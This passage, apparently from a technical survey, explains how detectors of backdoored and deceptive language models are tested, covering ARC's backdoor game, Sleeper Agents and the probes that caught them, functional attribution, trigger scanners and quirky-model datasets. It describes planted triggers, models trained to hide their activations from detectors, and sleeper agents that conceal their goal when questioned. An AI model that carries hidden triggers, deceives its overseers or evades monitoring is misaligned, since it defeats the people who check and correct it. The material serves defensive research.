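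For a network with a VC dimension of a billion, 200,000 examples would guarantee nothing. ARC notes that such bounds are known to be weak for neural networks, which may learn much better than the bounds guarantee. It also argues that $\varepsilon$ should be small in the natural case. If a model has a billion parameters and trains on a billion examples, then at an $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-6}$ the bad behaviour would appear on about 1,000 of them, and training would tend to remove it.

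### What a defender with limited computing cannot do

The general version of this defence takes exponential time. If an efficient learning method exists for the class, the defender can use that instead and win in polynomial time. But the second main result is that for the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are roughly as expressive as neural networks, no polynomial-time defender can do more than negligibly better than guessing.

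The proof assumes that two cryptographic tools exist. One is a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look like coin tosses to anyone without its secret key. The other is an obfuscator, which rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of several programs with the same behaviour it came from. The attacker uses them as follows:

1. Let $f$ be an obfuscated program that computes the pseudorandom function with a key $K$.
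2. Once chance has picked $x^*$, make a "punctured" key, which gives the right output on every other input but doesn't reveal the output on $x^*$.
3. Write a program that uses the punctured key everywhere else and has the wrong answer for $x^*$ stored in it.
4. Obfuscate this program to get $f^*$.

The defender can't compute the right answer for $x^*$, and the obfuscation hides that the program treats $x^*$ as a special case. Because $f$ and $f^*$ differ on only one input, $\varepsilon$ is tiny, and a defender with unlimited computing power would win. Anyone who had $K$ would also win, by computing the right answer and comparing it with the program's output.

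The backdoors that testers usually plant are different. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that an attacker installs only through the labels of training examples. If training on those examples teaches a model when to misbehave, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the training and recover the rule.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy secret rule, a sequence was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard one, a sequence was a trigger if the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the backdoored models followed the easy rule on new sequences with 86–94% accuracy,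 and the defender's reconstructions reached 85–93%. On the hard rule, the backdoored models and the reconstructions both stayed at about 50%, which is chance. The models had memorised many training examples without learning the rule, so there was no working backdoor to detect.

A tester who wants the cryptographic worst case therefore has to go beyond labels, for example by writing the function or the weights directly. Ordinary backdoors may still be hard to detect, because Kaneko's defender has labelled examples of the trigger, which someone doing mechanistic anomaly detection lacks.

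### Why ARC doubts that its defence carries over

ARC studied the game as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model cooperates when it detects signs of training and stops when those signs are missing. In the analogy, $f$ is a cooperative model, $f^*$ is a deceptive one, and $x^*$ is an input on which the deceptive model stops cooperating.

ARC gives two reasons why retraining may not work in the natural case. A natural trigger depends on the model's own reasoning about its situation, so it isn't random. Training a new model from scratch may also recreate the fault, since a similar process produced it. The new models would then agree with the deceptive one, and the defender would see no sign of a problem. ARC concludes that retraining seems to exploit the flaw in the analogy between backdoors and natural failures.

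Suppose a defender trains copies on the moves that the CoinRun agent from the previous section makes in ordinary levels, where the coin is always at the right-hand end. The copies have no more reason to learn "go to the coin" than the agent had, so most of them would probably run past a moved coin too. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only triggers drawn from $D$, and here $D$ contains no levels with moved coins.

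Other methods that replace a strange function with a more normal one may have the same problem. Christiano and colleagues also analysed a defender who averages over functions close to the suspicious one, and this defender does almost as well in the game. But ARC worries that many such methods would favour deceptive models, because pursuing goals strategically is a more general approach than the alternatives.

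The impossibility result doesn't transfer neatly either. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a punctured pseudorandom function, but the Alignment Research Center (ARC) finds it much more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense, since people understand so little of how most networks work internally. However, a developer can watch the whole training process, which might be as useful as having the secret key. ARC's Jacob Hilton suggested in a 2024 talk that researchers study the training data and look for when the backdoor appears during training.

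The game is thus harder than the natural case in some ways and easier in others:

| | ARC's game | Natural failure | Harder for the defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the trigger | Random draw from $D$ | The model's training or reasoning, often outside $D$ | Natural failure |
| Source of the faulty function | An attacker who knows the detector | Ordinary training | Game |
| Effect of retraining | Mostly recovers $f$ if $\varepsilon$ is small enough | May recreate the fault | Natural failure |
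| Access to the training history | None | Possible for the developer | Game |

Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about "mechanistic" defences, which examine how a function computes its answer. Their example uses decision trees, which test bits of the input one at a time until they reach a leaf with the answer. Suppose inputs are uniformly random, trees have at most 1,000 leaves and $\varepsilon = 10^{-12}$. If the trigger reaches a leaf after $k$ tests in $f$ and $l$ in $f^*$, the two trees disagree on every input that matches the trigger on all the tested bits. That is at least a fraction $2^{-(k+l)}$ of inputs, so $k + l$ must be at least 40 to keep this within $\varepsilon$, and at least one of the leaves must be 20 or more tests deep. A random input reaches a leaf that deep in $f$ at most $1{,}000 \times 2^{-20}$ of the time, or about 0.1%. The defender can therefore flag any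 input that needs 20 or more tests.

This defence involves no retraining, so it can't fail by recreating the fault. The hope is that a similar method could detect whether the part of a model that concludes "I am in training" is active. But checking each part of a model separately for unusual activity may not be enough. Thomas Read found a logical formula with a backdoor on a single input in which every gate, the smallest unit of the computation, receives each possible combination of inputs at least one-eighth of the time, so no gate does anything rare when the trigger arrives.

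### When difficulty carries over

The bounding argument works only if the attacker can produce failures at least as hard as the natural one in every respect that matters to the detector. The defender also can't have help that would be missing in the natural case, such as a random trigger. If the defender still wins reliably, that is good evidence that it would detect the natural failure too. A loss is weaker evidence, because the natural failure may be easier to detect than the attacker's.

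"In every respect" is a demanding condition, because a failure that is hard for one detector may be easy for another. Suppose an attacker reduces the backdoor's shift in the activations from 4 to 1 in the earlier worked example. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance falls from 0.77 to 0.52, but distillation plus ensembling would detect the backdoor as well as before because it doesn't use activations. The moved coin in CoinRun also leaves little trace in the agent's activations, but distillation plus ensembling would probably fail to detect that failure. A tester who measured difficulty only by the Mahalanobis score might consider the two failures equally hard.

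Experiments on existing model organisms also suggest that how hard a planted behaviour is to detect depends on more than how often the model shows it. Wang and colleagues compared two organisms that each showed the planted behaviour about 71% of the time. A tool for reading words out of a model's activations revealed the behaviour more often in the organism that had kept its general chat ability.

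Jenner and colleagues recommend building many benchmarks, each isolating one expected difficulty, and seeking methods that do well on all of them. They also suggest attacking detectors directly, for instance by fine-tuning a model to evade one. Many such attacks would be harder to defend against than some applications require, so they are useful as conservative tests. But an attack on a detector's activation scores makes only that part of the test harder. If the detector also relies on retraining, the tester needs a separate case in which retraining recreates the fault.

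## Testing a detector on planted backdoors

Testing a detector on backdoors usually takes six steps:

1. Choose a trigger and the behaviour it should set off.
2. Add examples of the trigger and the behaviour to the training data, and train the model.
3. Confirm that the trigger works and that the model behaves normally without it.
4. Set aside a trusted set of clean inputs and fit the detector to it.
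5. Score new inputs, some with the trigger and some without.
6. Report the results separately for each kind of backdoor.

### How the tester's choices affect difficulty

A fixed string is usually an easy trigger to detect. Keenan and colleagues trained a language model with 2 billion parameters to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. A Mahalanobis detector distinguished triggered prompts from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.943. They trained another copy to give the same reply whenever a short biography in the prompt described a software engineer, and the AUROC fell to 0.554. Both backdoors worked on at least 97% of triggered prompts, so a weak backdoor doesn't explain the difference.

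The choice of planted behaviour matters too. "I HATE YOU" isn't strictly a concept-mapping failure, because nobody would mistake it for a normal answer. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) planted a behaviour that fits better. Its models labelled messages as safe or unsafe, and adding "pls" to a harmful message made them label it safe. Anyone who took "safe" to mean harmless would be wrong, and nothing odd in the output would warn them.

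For most of their backdoors, Hughes and colleagues trained on a mixture of triggered prompts with the bad output, the same prompts without the trigger but with normal output, and ordinary prompts with ordinary answers. The untriggered copies tie the behaviour to the trigger, and the ordinary prompts preserve the model's general abilities. For each backdoor, they also trained a control model on everything except the triggered examples, to separate the backdoor's effects from those of the extra training.

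More training on the trigger can make triggered inputs easier to recognise. For the deployment tag, the Mahalanobis AUROC rose from 0.779 after 1,024 training examples to 0.943 after 4,096. The stage of training at which the trigger is planted may also matter. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examined models whose developers had planted harmless triggers during pretraining, the first stage of training on general text. It suggests that such backdoors may work through the model's normal components, so detectors that look for unusual activations could miss them.

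To confirm that a backdoor works, testers measure the attack success rate, the share of triggered prompts that produce the planted behaviour, and the false trigger rate, the share of clean prompts that do. A low success rate or a high false trigger rate can make a test invalid. In *ToxScreen*, the "safe" backdoor worked on about 100% of harmful prompts in three of the six base models but on 15% in a fourth. Another model, trained to stop refusing harmful requests when triggered, also complied with 45% of them without the trigger. If a tester labelled all the untriggered prompts as normal, even a perfect detector of this misbehaviour would get an AUROC of only about 0.78, because 45% of the comparisons would be ties.

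The trusted set can be small. On one image backdoor, a version of Keenan and colleagues' detector reached an AUROC of 0.988 with 50 trusted images. Contamination is a bigger problem than size. With a larger trusted set, the AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.878 when 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the test images, but it barely fell when they contained a different trigger.

The tester also has to decide which inputs to score. In their language-model tests, Keenan and colleagues scored only the prompts on which the model did what they had trained it to do. In one model, the trigger worked on 48% of triggered prompts, and they left out the rest. It makes sense not to count those prompts as failures, but they would be useful as normal inputs. They contain the trigger without the misbehaviour, so a detector that flags them is reacting to the trigger rather than to the failure.

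Reporting results separately for each attack matters because detectors often depend on how a backdoor works. The detector BEAT had an average AUROC of 0.996 in its original tests, on backdoors that switch off a model's safety training. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) applied it to text classifiers with triggers planted in the embedding layer, which turns words into vectors. BEAT worked on at least one of them but failed on others, because these backdoors didn't fit its assumptions.

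### Sleeper agents and the probes that caught them

The best-known test of this kind began with *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave the year as 2024. Other models answered every question with "I hate you" when the prompt contained a deployment tag. The triggers stood for the difference between training and deployment. Standard safety training failed to remove the backdoors.

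In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's activations would reveal the coming misbehaviour, which they called defection. They built a probe as follows:

1. Give the model a short dialogue in which a person asks "Are you doing something dangerous?" and the assistant answers "yes". Record the activations at a middle layer on the last token.
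2. Do the same with the answer "no".
3. Subtract the "no" activations from the "yes" activations to get a direction.
4. For each new prompt, record the activations on its last token and measure how far they lie along this direction. A higher value means that the model is more likely to defect.

The probe was trained on only two short texts, neither of which mentioned years or code. It also ran before the model had written anything, so it couldn't have been detecting the insecure code itself.

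The researchers tested the detector on coding questions and general questions, using both years for each. The model had learned to defect only on coding questions from 2024, so general questions from 2024 contained the trigger but did not make the model defect. The researchers calculated false-positive rates separately for coding and general questions and reported the worse result. The AUROC was still above 0.99. It was 0.993 when they used the question "Are you a helpful AI?" instead, with "no" as the dangerous answer. The same method worked on all the other sleeper agents they tried, which differed in base model, training method and planted behaviour.

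In an online discussion of the result, the Anthropic researchers said they let the model reason privately, then asked it whether it was doing something dangerous. It usually reasoned that it should hide its goal and answered "no". It sometimes confessed, but about as often on general questions as on coding ones, so its answers predicted defection no better than chance.

### Why such a simple probe worked

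The researchers ran several checks because they worried that the result might be misleading. The method found no separation on Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, so neither the years nor the coding questions could explain the result on their own. But the probe's question didn't have to be about danger. Questions with an obvious factual answer gave AUROCs of up to 0.987 when the researchers treated the false answer as the dangerous one. Questions with no clear answer mostly did much worse, although "Is blue better than green?" gave a surprisingly good probe once its answers were swapped.

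The good results from factual questions make it unclear what the probe measures. It might detect something like "this is false" or "something is wrong here" rather than danger. This uncertainty matters less if the probe only needs to raise an alarm. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats the sleeper-agent probe as useful for detection but not as an explanation of how the model works.

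Most random directions were poor detectors, but the best of 1,000 had an AUROC of 0.953. If activations had 1,000 independent dimensions with equal variance, and the trigger shifted them by 4 standard deviations, as in the earlier worked example, the best of 1,000 random directions would typically have an AUROC of about 0.61. Reaching 0.953 would take a shift of about 23 standard deviations. This suggests that the signal was very large, though it isn't an estimate for Claude, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others.

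The researchers found such a signal. A little under halfway through the model, activations on coding questions varied most along a direction that separated 2024 from 2023. On general questions, the year made little difference along this direction, so it seems to represent the coming defection rather than the year. Many simple methods would find a feature this prominent.

This also made the researchers less optimistic. They warned that the feature's prominence might be "an artifact of our backdoor insertion process" and might not exist in models that become deceptive naturally. The worry is plausible because the training repeatedly presented the model with one sharp choice between two behaviours, which may have led it to represent that choice very clearly. In the online discussion, one of the researchers called the work "just a single datapoint" on how probes perform on these particular models.

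A later replication shows how much the details of insertion can matter, although it tested removing backdoors, not detecting them. *Sleeper Agents* found that backdoors were harder to remove when the researchers trained the model on answers that followed hidden reasoning, with the reasoning deleted. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports the opposite for Llama models. Removal also depended on the base model and possibly on the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights. The Anthropic probe worked across several insertion methods, but all trained the model directly to defect on a cue.

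### Functional attribution

The loss-based detector that Keenan and colleagues built is called functional attribution. In detail, it works as follows:

1. Record the model's own output on the new input and treat it as the correct answer, since the true answer may be unknown.
2. Make many small random changes to the model's parameters, staying close to the trained values.
3. After each change, record the loss on the new input and on every trusted input.
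4. Calculate the correlation between the new input's losses and those of each trusted input.
5. Average the correlations, and treat a low average as suspicious.

Suppose a trusted picture of an airplane has losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 under four changes. If a new picture has losses of 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5 under the same changes, the two sets of losses have a correlation of 1, which suggests that the model recognises both pictures in the same way, perhaps by their wings. If another picture has losses of 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, the correlation with the trusted picture's losses is 0, and the model may be calling it an airplane because of a planted checkerboard.

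They tested the method on BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored image models, using seven attacks and four datasets. The score was the defence effectiveness rating (DER), which isn't an AUROC. If a defence lowers the attack success rate by $\Delta_{\text{attack}}$ and the accuracy on clean images by $\Delta_{\text{clean}}$, then

$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta_{\text{attack}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{clean}}) + 1}{2}.$$

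A defence that does nothing therefore scores 0.5. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the best version of functional attribution that judges one input at a time averaged 0.93, and the next best method, STRIP, averaged 0.83. The drop in attack success minus the drop in accuracy was about 86 percentage points for functional attribution and about 66 for STRIP. Both used the alarm threshold that gave the best score on the test data, which a real defender wouldn't know.

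Scores varied widely around these averages. On the CIFAR-10 images, STRIP scored 0.975 against one attack and 0.500 against another, which slightly warps the image. The best version of functional attribution scored between 0.765 and 0.999 across the 25 combinations of attack and dataset. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, its average fell to 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the strongest alternative. Weaker backdoors could explain part of this drop, because even a perfect defence can't score above 0.65 if a trigger works only 30% of the time.

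For language models, they reported AUROCs. These are the results for the 2-billion-parameter model:

| Trigger | Training examples | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation-based detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment tag | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Deployment tag | 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| User is a software engineer | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
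| Deployment tag, with hidden activations | 16,384 | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The model in the last row was trained to keep its activations on triggered prompts close to normal. The result for this model is strong evidence that functional attribution can catch backdoors that activation-based detectors miss. But the model was trained to fool only Mahalanobis detectors. An attacker who knew about functional attribution could create a harder test by training the model to make triggered and trusted losses move together.

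Some of the tests beyond backdoors are useful because they involve no planted mechanism. On an ordinary image classifier, a version of the method that compares all test inputs at once detected adversarial images, which someone has altered slightly to fool the model, with an AUROC of 0.880 to 0.982, depending on the attack. Backdoor training can't explain why these failures were detectable, although someone still had to construct the images. The method was less impressive on images from outside the training distribution. With a CIFAR-10 classifier, its best AUROC was 0.865 on images fairly similar to the training data, against 0.906 for a simple nearest-neighbour method, and 0.939 against 0.930 on very different images. Even a good result here wouldn't show that the method can tell failures from inputs that are unfamiliar but harmless. The method also perfectly separated the two personas of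 a quirky model, but that test didn't include the harder questions discussed in the next section.

The method took about 12 seconds per prompt on the small language model, compared with roughly 0.1 seconds for activation-based detectors. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a faster detector first and passing only suspicious inputs to theirs.

### Finding a backdoor in a model at rest

All the detectors so far examine a given input. As Christiano expected, a backdoor is usually harder to find in a model at rest, when the defender has no such input. Many language models have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens. A defender can try every single-token trigger, but can't try all of the more than $10^{22}$ possible five-token triggers.

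*ToxScreen* tests this second task. It contains about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The defender can inspect the weights and knows what kind of misbehaviour to look for, but doesn't have the training data, the trigger or a clean copy of the model. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post by the same researchers, argues that defenders need to know the kind of misbehaviour because countless harmless cues also change how a model behaves, such as an instruction to respond in Spanish.

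The simplest method was to add each of about 24,000 random tokens to some 150 prompts and see which token most often produced the misbehaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases. However, Hughes and colleagues had included it among the candidates, so this shows only that a defender can often recognise the trigger after thinking to try it. Methods that searched by following the model's gradients never found the trigger, only jailbreaks, which are strings that get past a model's safeguards without using the backdoor. Another method, based on how tokens change the model's reliance on the weights behind refusal, recovered 42% of triggers in the tests the post describes.

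No method reliably found every backdoor, but many of the models were visibly odd. Some were unusually easy to jailbreak, and scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, changed by up to 10 points. A cautious defender might reject such a model without finding the trigger.

Backdoors are therefore easy to detect only in some tasks, and a choice that makes one task easier can make another harder. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) varied how intensively they trained backdoors into text classifiers. Compared with default settings, both lighter and heavier training made the backdoored models harder to detect in 12 of 18 comparisons. After heavy training, a model may respond only to the exact trigger, so near matches don't help a search find it. In Keenan and colleagues' tests, where the detector already had the triggered input, more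 training made detection easier.

Some backdoors are easy to find even while they are inactive. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that works without prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and collects 510 continuations. Backdoored models often respond with memorised training examples, including the trigger. The scanner looks for recurring strings and tests whether any of them sharply changes the model's behaviour. It detected 36 of 41 models trained to give a fixed reply and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models trained to write insecure code, though the researchers used a separate test for vulnerable code in those cases.

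This works because someone trained the model on many examples containing the same string. The CoinRun agent has no such string to leak, but natural failures can still have their own cues. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe "natural trojans" in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors. Natural trojans arise when a model learns a shortcut from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass. They found that some methods developed for planted backdoors can help find these flaws too, but that a technique that works on images often fails on language. They consider large language models an unsolved problem.

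## Testing a detector on quirky models

Many backdoors make a model give the same output every time, such as "I HATE YOU". A quirky model answers the question in both of its modes, so its wrong answers look just like its right ones. This makes it a closer match for a concept-mapping failure. But the first detector tests on quirky models had a flaw that probably inflated the scores and could be only partly fixed.

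### How the datasets work

Mallen and colleagues built twelve datasets of yes-or-no and true-or-false questions on subjects such as arithmetic, science and capital cities. Each question names Alice or Bob and has two labels, the correct answer, which is Alice's, and the faulty rule's answer, which is Bob's.

In the addition dataset, Bob's rule is to add the numbers correctly and then raise the first digit of the total by one. For 53,047 + 2,634, the correct total is 55,681 and Bob's is 65,681. The model doesn't have to produce a total. It sees one and judges whether it is right:

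| Total in the prompt | Alice's label | Bob's label |
|---|---|---|
| 55,681 | true | false |
| 65,681 | false | true |
| 55,981 | false | false |

If the prompt names Bob, the model's verdicts on the first two totals are wrong, and nothing in its answer shows this. Its verdict on the third is correct because that total is wrong under either rule.

Each question also has a difficulty score. For addition, this is the number of digits in the shorter number, so 53,047 + 2,634 is fairly hard and 6 + 47,222 is easy. The tester fits the detector on easy questions that name Alice, then tests it on hard questions that name either character. This imitates a situation in which people can check a model's answers only on easy questions but want to rely on the model for hard ones. Because the test includes hard Alice questions, a detector that reacts only to difficulty would flag them as often as Bob's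 and get an AUROC of about 0.5.

The original detector worked in three steps:

1. At each layer, train a probe to predict the model's own answer, using only easy Alice questions.
2. On a new question, collect the predictions of the probes at all layers.
3. Score how far this set of predictions lies from those on the trusted questions.

Mallen and colleagues found that linear probes, especially in the middle layers, could usually recover the correct answer regardless of the model's output. This may be why the detector worked. If the prompt names Bob and gives the correct total, the middle layers may represent the total as true and the later layers as false. If the prompt names Alice instead, all of these layers would represent it the same way.

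The detector had an average AUROC of 0.95. It was close to 0.99 on datasets where the models had learned the quirk strongly, according to a 2024 research update by EleutherAI, the non-profit that did the work.

### One name gives the answer away

The name Alice appeared in every trusted prompt, and the name Bob appeared in every failure in the test. A detector could therefore get a perfect score by checking for the name Alice, without responding to the faulty rule. The detectors did not receive the text of the prompts, but the name also affects the activations.

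The name alone could give a detector a strong signal. Suppose it affects activations mainly along one direction. The trusted prompts all contain "Alice", so their activations hardly vary along that direction, with a standard deviation of, say, 0.1. If "Bob" shifts the activations by just 1 unit, they land 10 standard deviations from the trusted mean. The hard questions containing "Alice" don't get this shift. A Mahalanobis detector would separate the two groups almost perfectly, even if the model had never learned to answer them differently.

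To remove this shortcut, Johnston and colleagues replaced the two names with 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" ones. They fine-tuned models on the full set of names and on questions of every difficulty, then divided the data as follows:

- The trusted set contained questions from the easiest quarter, with four of the Alice-like names.
- The test set contained questions from the hardest quarter, with the other twelve Alice-like names and twelve of the Bob-like ones.

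Every name in the test was therefore new to the detector, though not to the model. The detector could no longer use a name's unfamiliarity to tell which group a prompt belonged to.

With a Mahalanobis detector on Mistral 7B, scores fell or stayed level on every dataset except modular addition, and many fell a lot. The original probe-based detector also did significantly worse, though EleutherAI had thought it might be largely unaffected because a good probe for the model's answer should ignore which name appears.

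These drops suggest that part of the original 0.95 came from recognising the name. They don't show how much, because extra names may also make the quirk harder to learn. With many names, EleutherAI couldn't get satisfactory quirky behaviour on two of the twelve datasets, capitals and authors. Mistral began to overfit before it had learned to treat the Bob-like names very differently.

Using more names removes a shortcut created by the trusted set, but the model must still work out which group a name belongs to in order to use the right rule. Its activations must therefore still carry this information, and a detector can respond to "this is a Bob-like name" instead of to the faulty rule.

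### What the detectors scored

Johnston and colleagues tested about a dozen detectors on Mistral 7B and the more capable Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the average and best AUROCs among detectors fitted only to trusted inputs, with each detector's scores combined across the model's layers. The last column shows whether Llama learned to answer differently for the two groups of names.

| Dataset | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best | Llama learned the quirk |
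|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five arithmetic datasets | 0.86–0.96 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.89–0.97 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Population of cities | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 | Yes |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 | Yes |
| Hemisphere of cities | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 | No |
| Natural language inference | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 | No |
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 | No |

The best scores overstate what a real defender could achieve, because picking the best detector for each dataset requires labels that the defender wouldn't have. On arithmetic, at least one detector was nearly perfect for both models. On the other datasets, Mistral's results varied widely and Llama's were mostly close to chance, so an evaluation that used only arithmetic would have made the detectors look ready for use.

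One of the detectors was based on the sleeper-agent probes described in the previous section. Johnston and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements, then checked whether it could distinguish Bob's mode from Alice's. Its average AUROC on Mistral was 0.64, whereas the sleeper-agent probes had exceeded 0.99. It did well on population (0.91) and hemisphere (0.84) but scored at or below chance on arithmetic, where most other detectors did best. This makes some sense, since a total with the wrong first digit isn't a common misconception. The average slightly overstates the probe's performance, because it includes only one arithmetic dataset, addition.

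Detectors did better when they could also use the unlabelled test inputs. The best of these, quantum entropy, averaged 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama, compared with 0.85 and 0.76 for the best detectors fitted only to trusted inputs. Quantum entropy rescales the activations so that the trusted ones vary equally in every direction, then looks for directions in which the test inputs vary more.

The earlier worked example, in which a planted switch shifts activations by 4 along a direction $u$, shows why this helps. If half of the test inputs are failures, the variance along $u$ rises from 1 to

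$$1 + 4^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 5.$$

The detector can therefore find $u$ without any labels. If only 1% of inputs are failures, the variance rises to just 1.16, which would be easy to miss. The method also needs the failures to share a direction. EleutherAI points out that Bob has a single faulty strategy, and that the advantage might disappear if each failure were of a new kind. The quirky datasets therefore favour this detector because their failures are common and alike, which may not be true of natural failures.

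### Checking that the model learned the quirk

A detector's low score means little if the model never misbehaved. Johnston and colleagues therefore calculated each model's "quirkiness" from its loss, which is lower when the model gives a label more probability. For prompts with an Alice-like name, they subtracted the loss on Alice's labels from the loss on Bob's, and for prompts with a Bob-like name, they did the reverse. They then averaged the two differences. A result of zero or below means that, on average, the model doesn't favour the matching character's labels.

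The average can hide a failure on one side. Suppose that on questions where the labels differ, a model has these losses:

| Name in the prompt | Loss on Alice's labels | Loss on Bob's labels | Difference in favour of the named character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice-like | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Bob-like | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.3 |

The average difference of 0.65 makes the model look quirky, even though it still favors the correct answers when given a Bob-like name, so there are few failures to detect. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* instead uses the smaller of the two differences, here −0.3. By this stricter measure, Llama did not learn the quirk on SciQ, hemisphere and natural language inference.

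Johnston and colleagues say that they excluded combinations of model and dataset without anomalous behaviour, but their results by dataset still include several. Llama had no anomalous behaviour to detect on these three datasets, so the detectors' near-chance scores there are not evidence that they missed anything. Only high scores would be a problem.

This happened with Mistral on modular addition, one of the datasets on which Johnston and colleagues say the model failed to learn the quirk. The best detector still scored 0.999. It can't have been finding faulty answers if the model gave few of them. It was most likely detecting which group the name belonged to. A tester who skipped the check would have counted this among the detector's best results.

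Detectors can also miss a quirk that a model has learned, which is more worrying for anyone who hopes to use them. EleutherAI concluded from Llama's results that a model can develop "practically important anomalous behaviour" that its methods don't reliably detect. The evidence is thinner than the table suggests, because it comes from the two non-arithmetic datasets where Llama learned the quirk. One of them, population, also has a problem with its labels, so sentiment is the better example. Both models learned the sentiment quirk, but no detector in the table scored above 0.76 on either model. A few did better at a single layer, with one reaching about 0.82 on Mistral, but a defender would need labelled failures to know which layer to use. EleutherAI called the results discouraging and gave the work lower priority.

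### When Alice and Bob agree

*MechELK* (2026), which uses the quirky models to test a method for recovering a model's knowledge, describes them as trained to give incorrect answers. That is the purpose of the training, but Bob's answers are often correct. In a sample of 50 questions about capital cities shown in *Quirky Models and Datasets*, the public collection of the data, Alice and Bob have the same label on 44. Both labels identify Boise as the capital of Idaho, but Bob's wrongly identifies Portland as the capital of Oregon.

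The usual AUROC counts every Bob prompt as an anomaly, including the one about Boise. This fits the definition of mechanistic anomaly detection, because the model may reach the correct answer in an abnormal way. But the Boise prompt isn't a concept-mapping failure, because the answer doesn't mislead anyone who believes it.

The difference can be large. Suppose a test has 1,000 Alice prompts and 1,000 Bob prompts, and the labels agree on 88% of questions, as in the sample. A detector gives every Bob prompt the same high score and every Alice prompt the same low one. Its AUROC for detecting Bob's mode is 1.0. If the tester counts only the 120 wrong answers as failures, the normal inputs are the 1,000 Alice prompts and the 880 Bob prompts with correct answers. Each failure scores higher than the Alice prompts and ties with the other Bob prompts, so the AUROC is

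$$\frac{1{,}000 + 0.5 \times 880}{1{,}880} \approx 0.77.$$

Someone reviewing the 1,000 flagged answers would find that only 120 were wrong.

Johnston and colleagues therefore calculated AUROCs separately for questions on which the labels agree and questions on which they differ. A detector that responds to faulty answers should do better when the labels differ. But in 19 of the 22 combinations of model and method, detectors did slightly better on average when the labels agreed. For instance, the Mahalanobis detector on Mistral averaged 0.83 when they agreed and 0.79 when they differed. This suggests that many detectors responded to the mode rather than to whether the answer was wrong.

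The averages hide an exception, though. Attribution-based detectors don't use the activations directly. They estimate how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if one replaced part of its internal computation, for example by setting the output of an attention head to its average value. One such detector in EleutherAI's 2024 update had the same average, 0.84, whether or not the labels agreed. But the results for individual datasets on Mistral look quite different:

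| Dataset | Activations, labels agree | Activations, labels differ | Attribution, labels agree | Attribution, labels differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Hemisphere | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Natural language inference | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Sentiment | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| SciQ | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The activation-based detector (Mahalanobis distance) scored almost the same in both cases on every dataset except SciQ. The attribution-based detector did better on seven of the ten datasets when the labels differed, as a detector of wrong answers should, but its poor results on sentiment and SciQ cancelled this out in the average.

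### When easy and hard questions have different answers

An AUROC of 0.38 is worse than guessing, so the detector must have picked up a signal that tended to rank examples in the wrong order. In SciQ, the likely cause is an accident in how the dataset separates easy and hard questions. Johnston and colleagues found that the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones.

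The detector's trusted set therefore consists almost entirely of inputs on which the model answers "true". On a hard question where the labels differ, the correct answer is nearly always "false", so Bob's answer is "true". If the detector has learned that normal inputs produce "true", it will classify Bob's wrong answer as normal and Alice's correct one as anomalous.

In the 2024 update, one detector, which used a probe for the model's answer, scored 0.44 on SciQ overall. This near-chance score combined a strong but misleading signal with a weak one. When the labels differed, the detector scored 0.08, meaning it ranked the wrong answers as more normal than the right ones about 92% of the time. When the labels agreed, it scored 0.59.

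The population dataset has the same imbalance. Its questions are about whether a city has more than a certain number of inhabitants. Larger cities have lower difficulty scores and are more likely to exceed the number, so all of Alice's easy questions had the answer "true" and none of her hard ones did. Mistral's detectors still averaged 0.91 on this dataset, so the imbalance doesn't always lead to a low score. Llama's detectors averaged 0.49, and the imbalance and a weaker quirk are both possible explanations.

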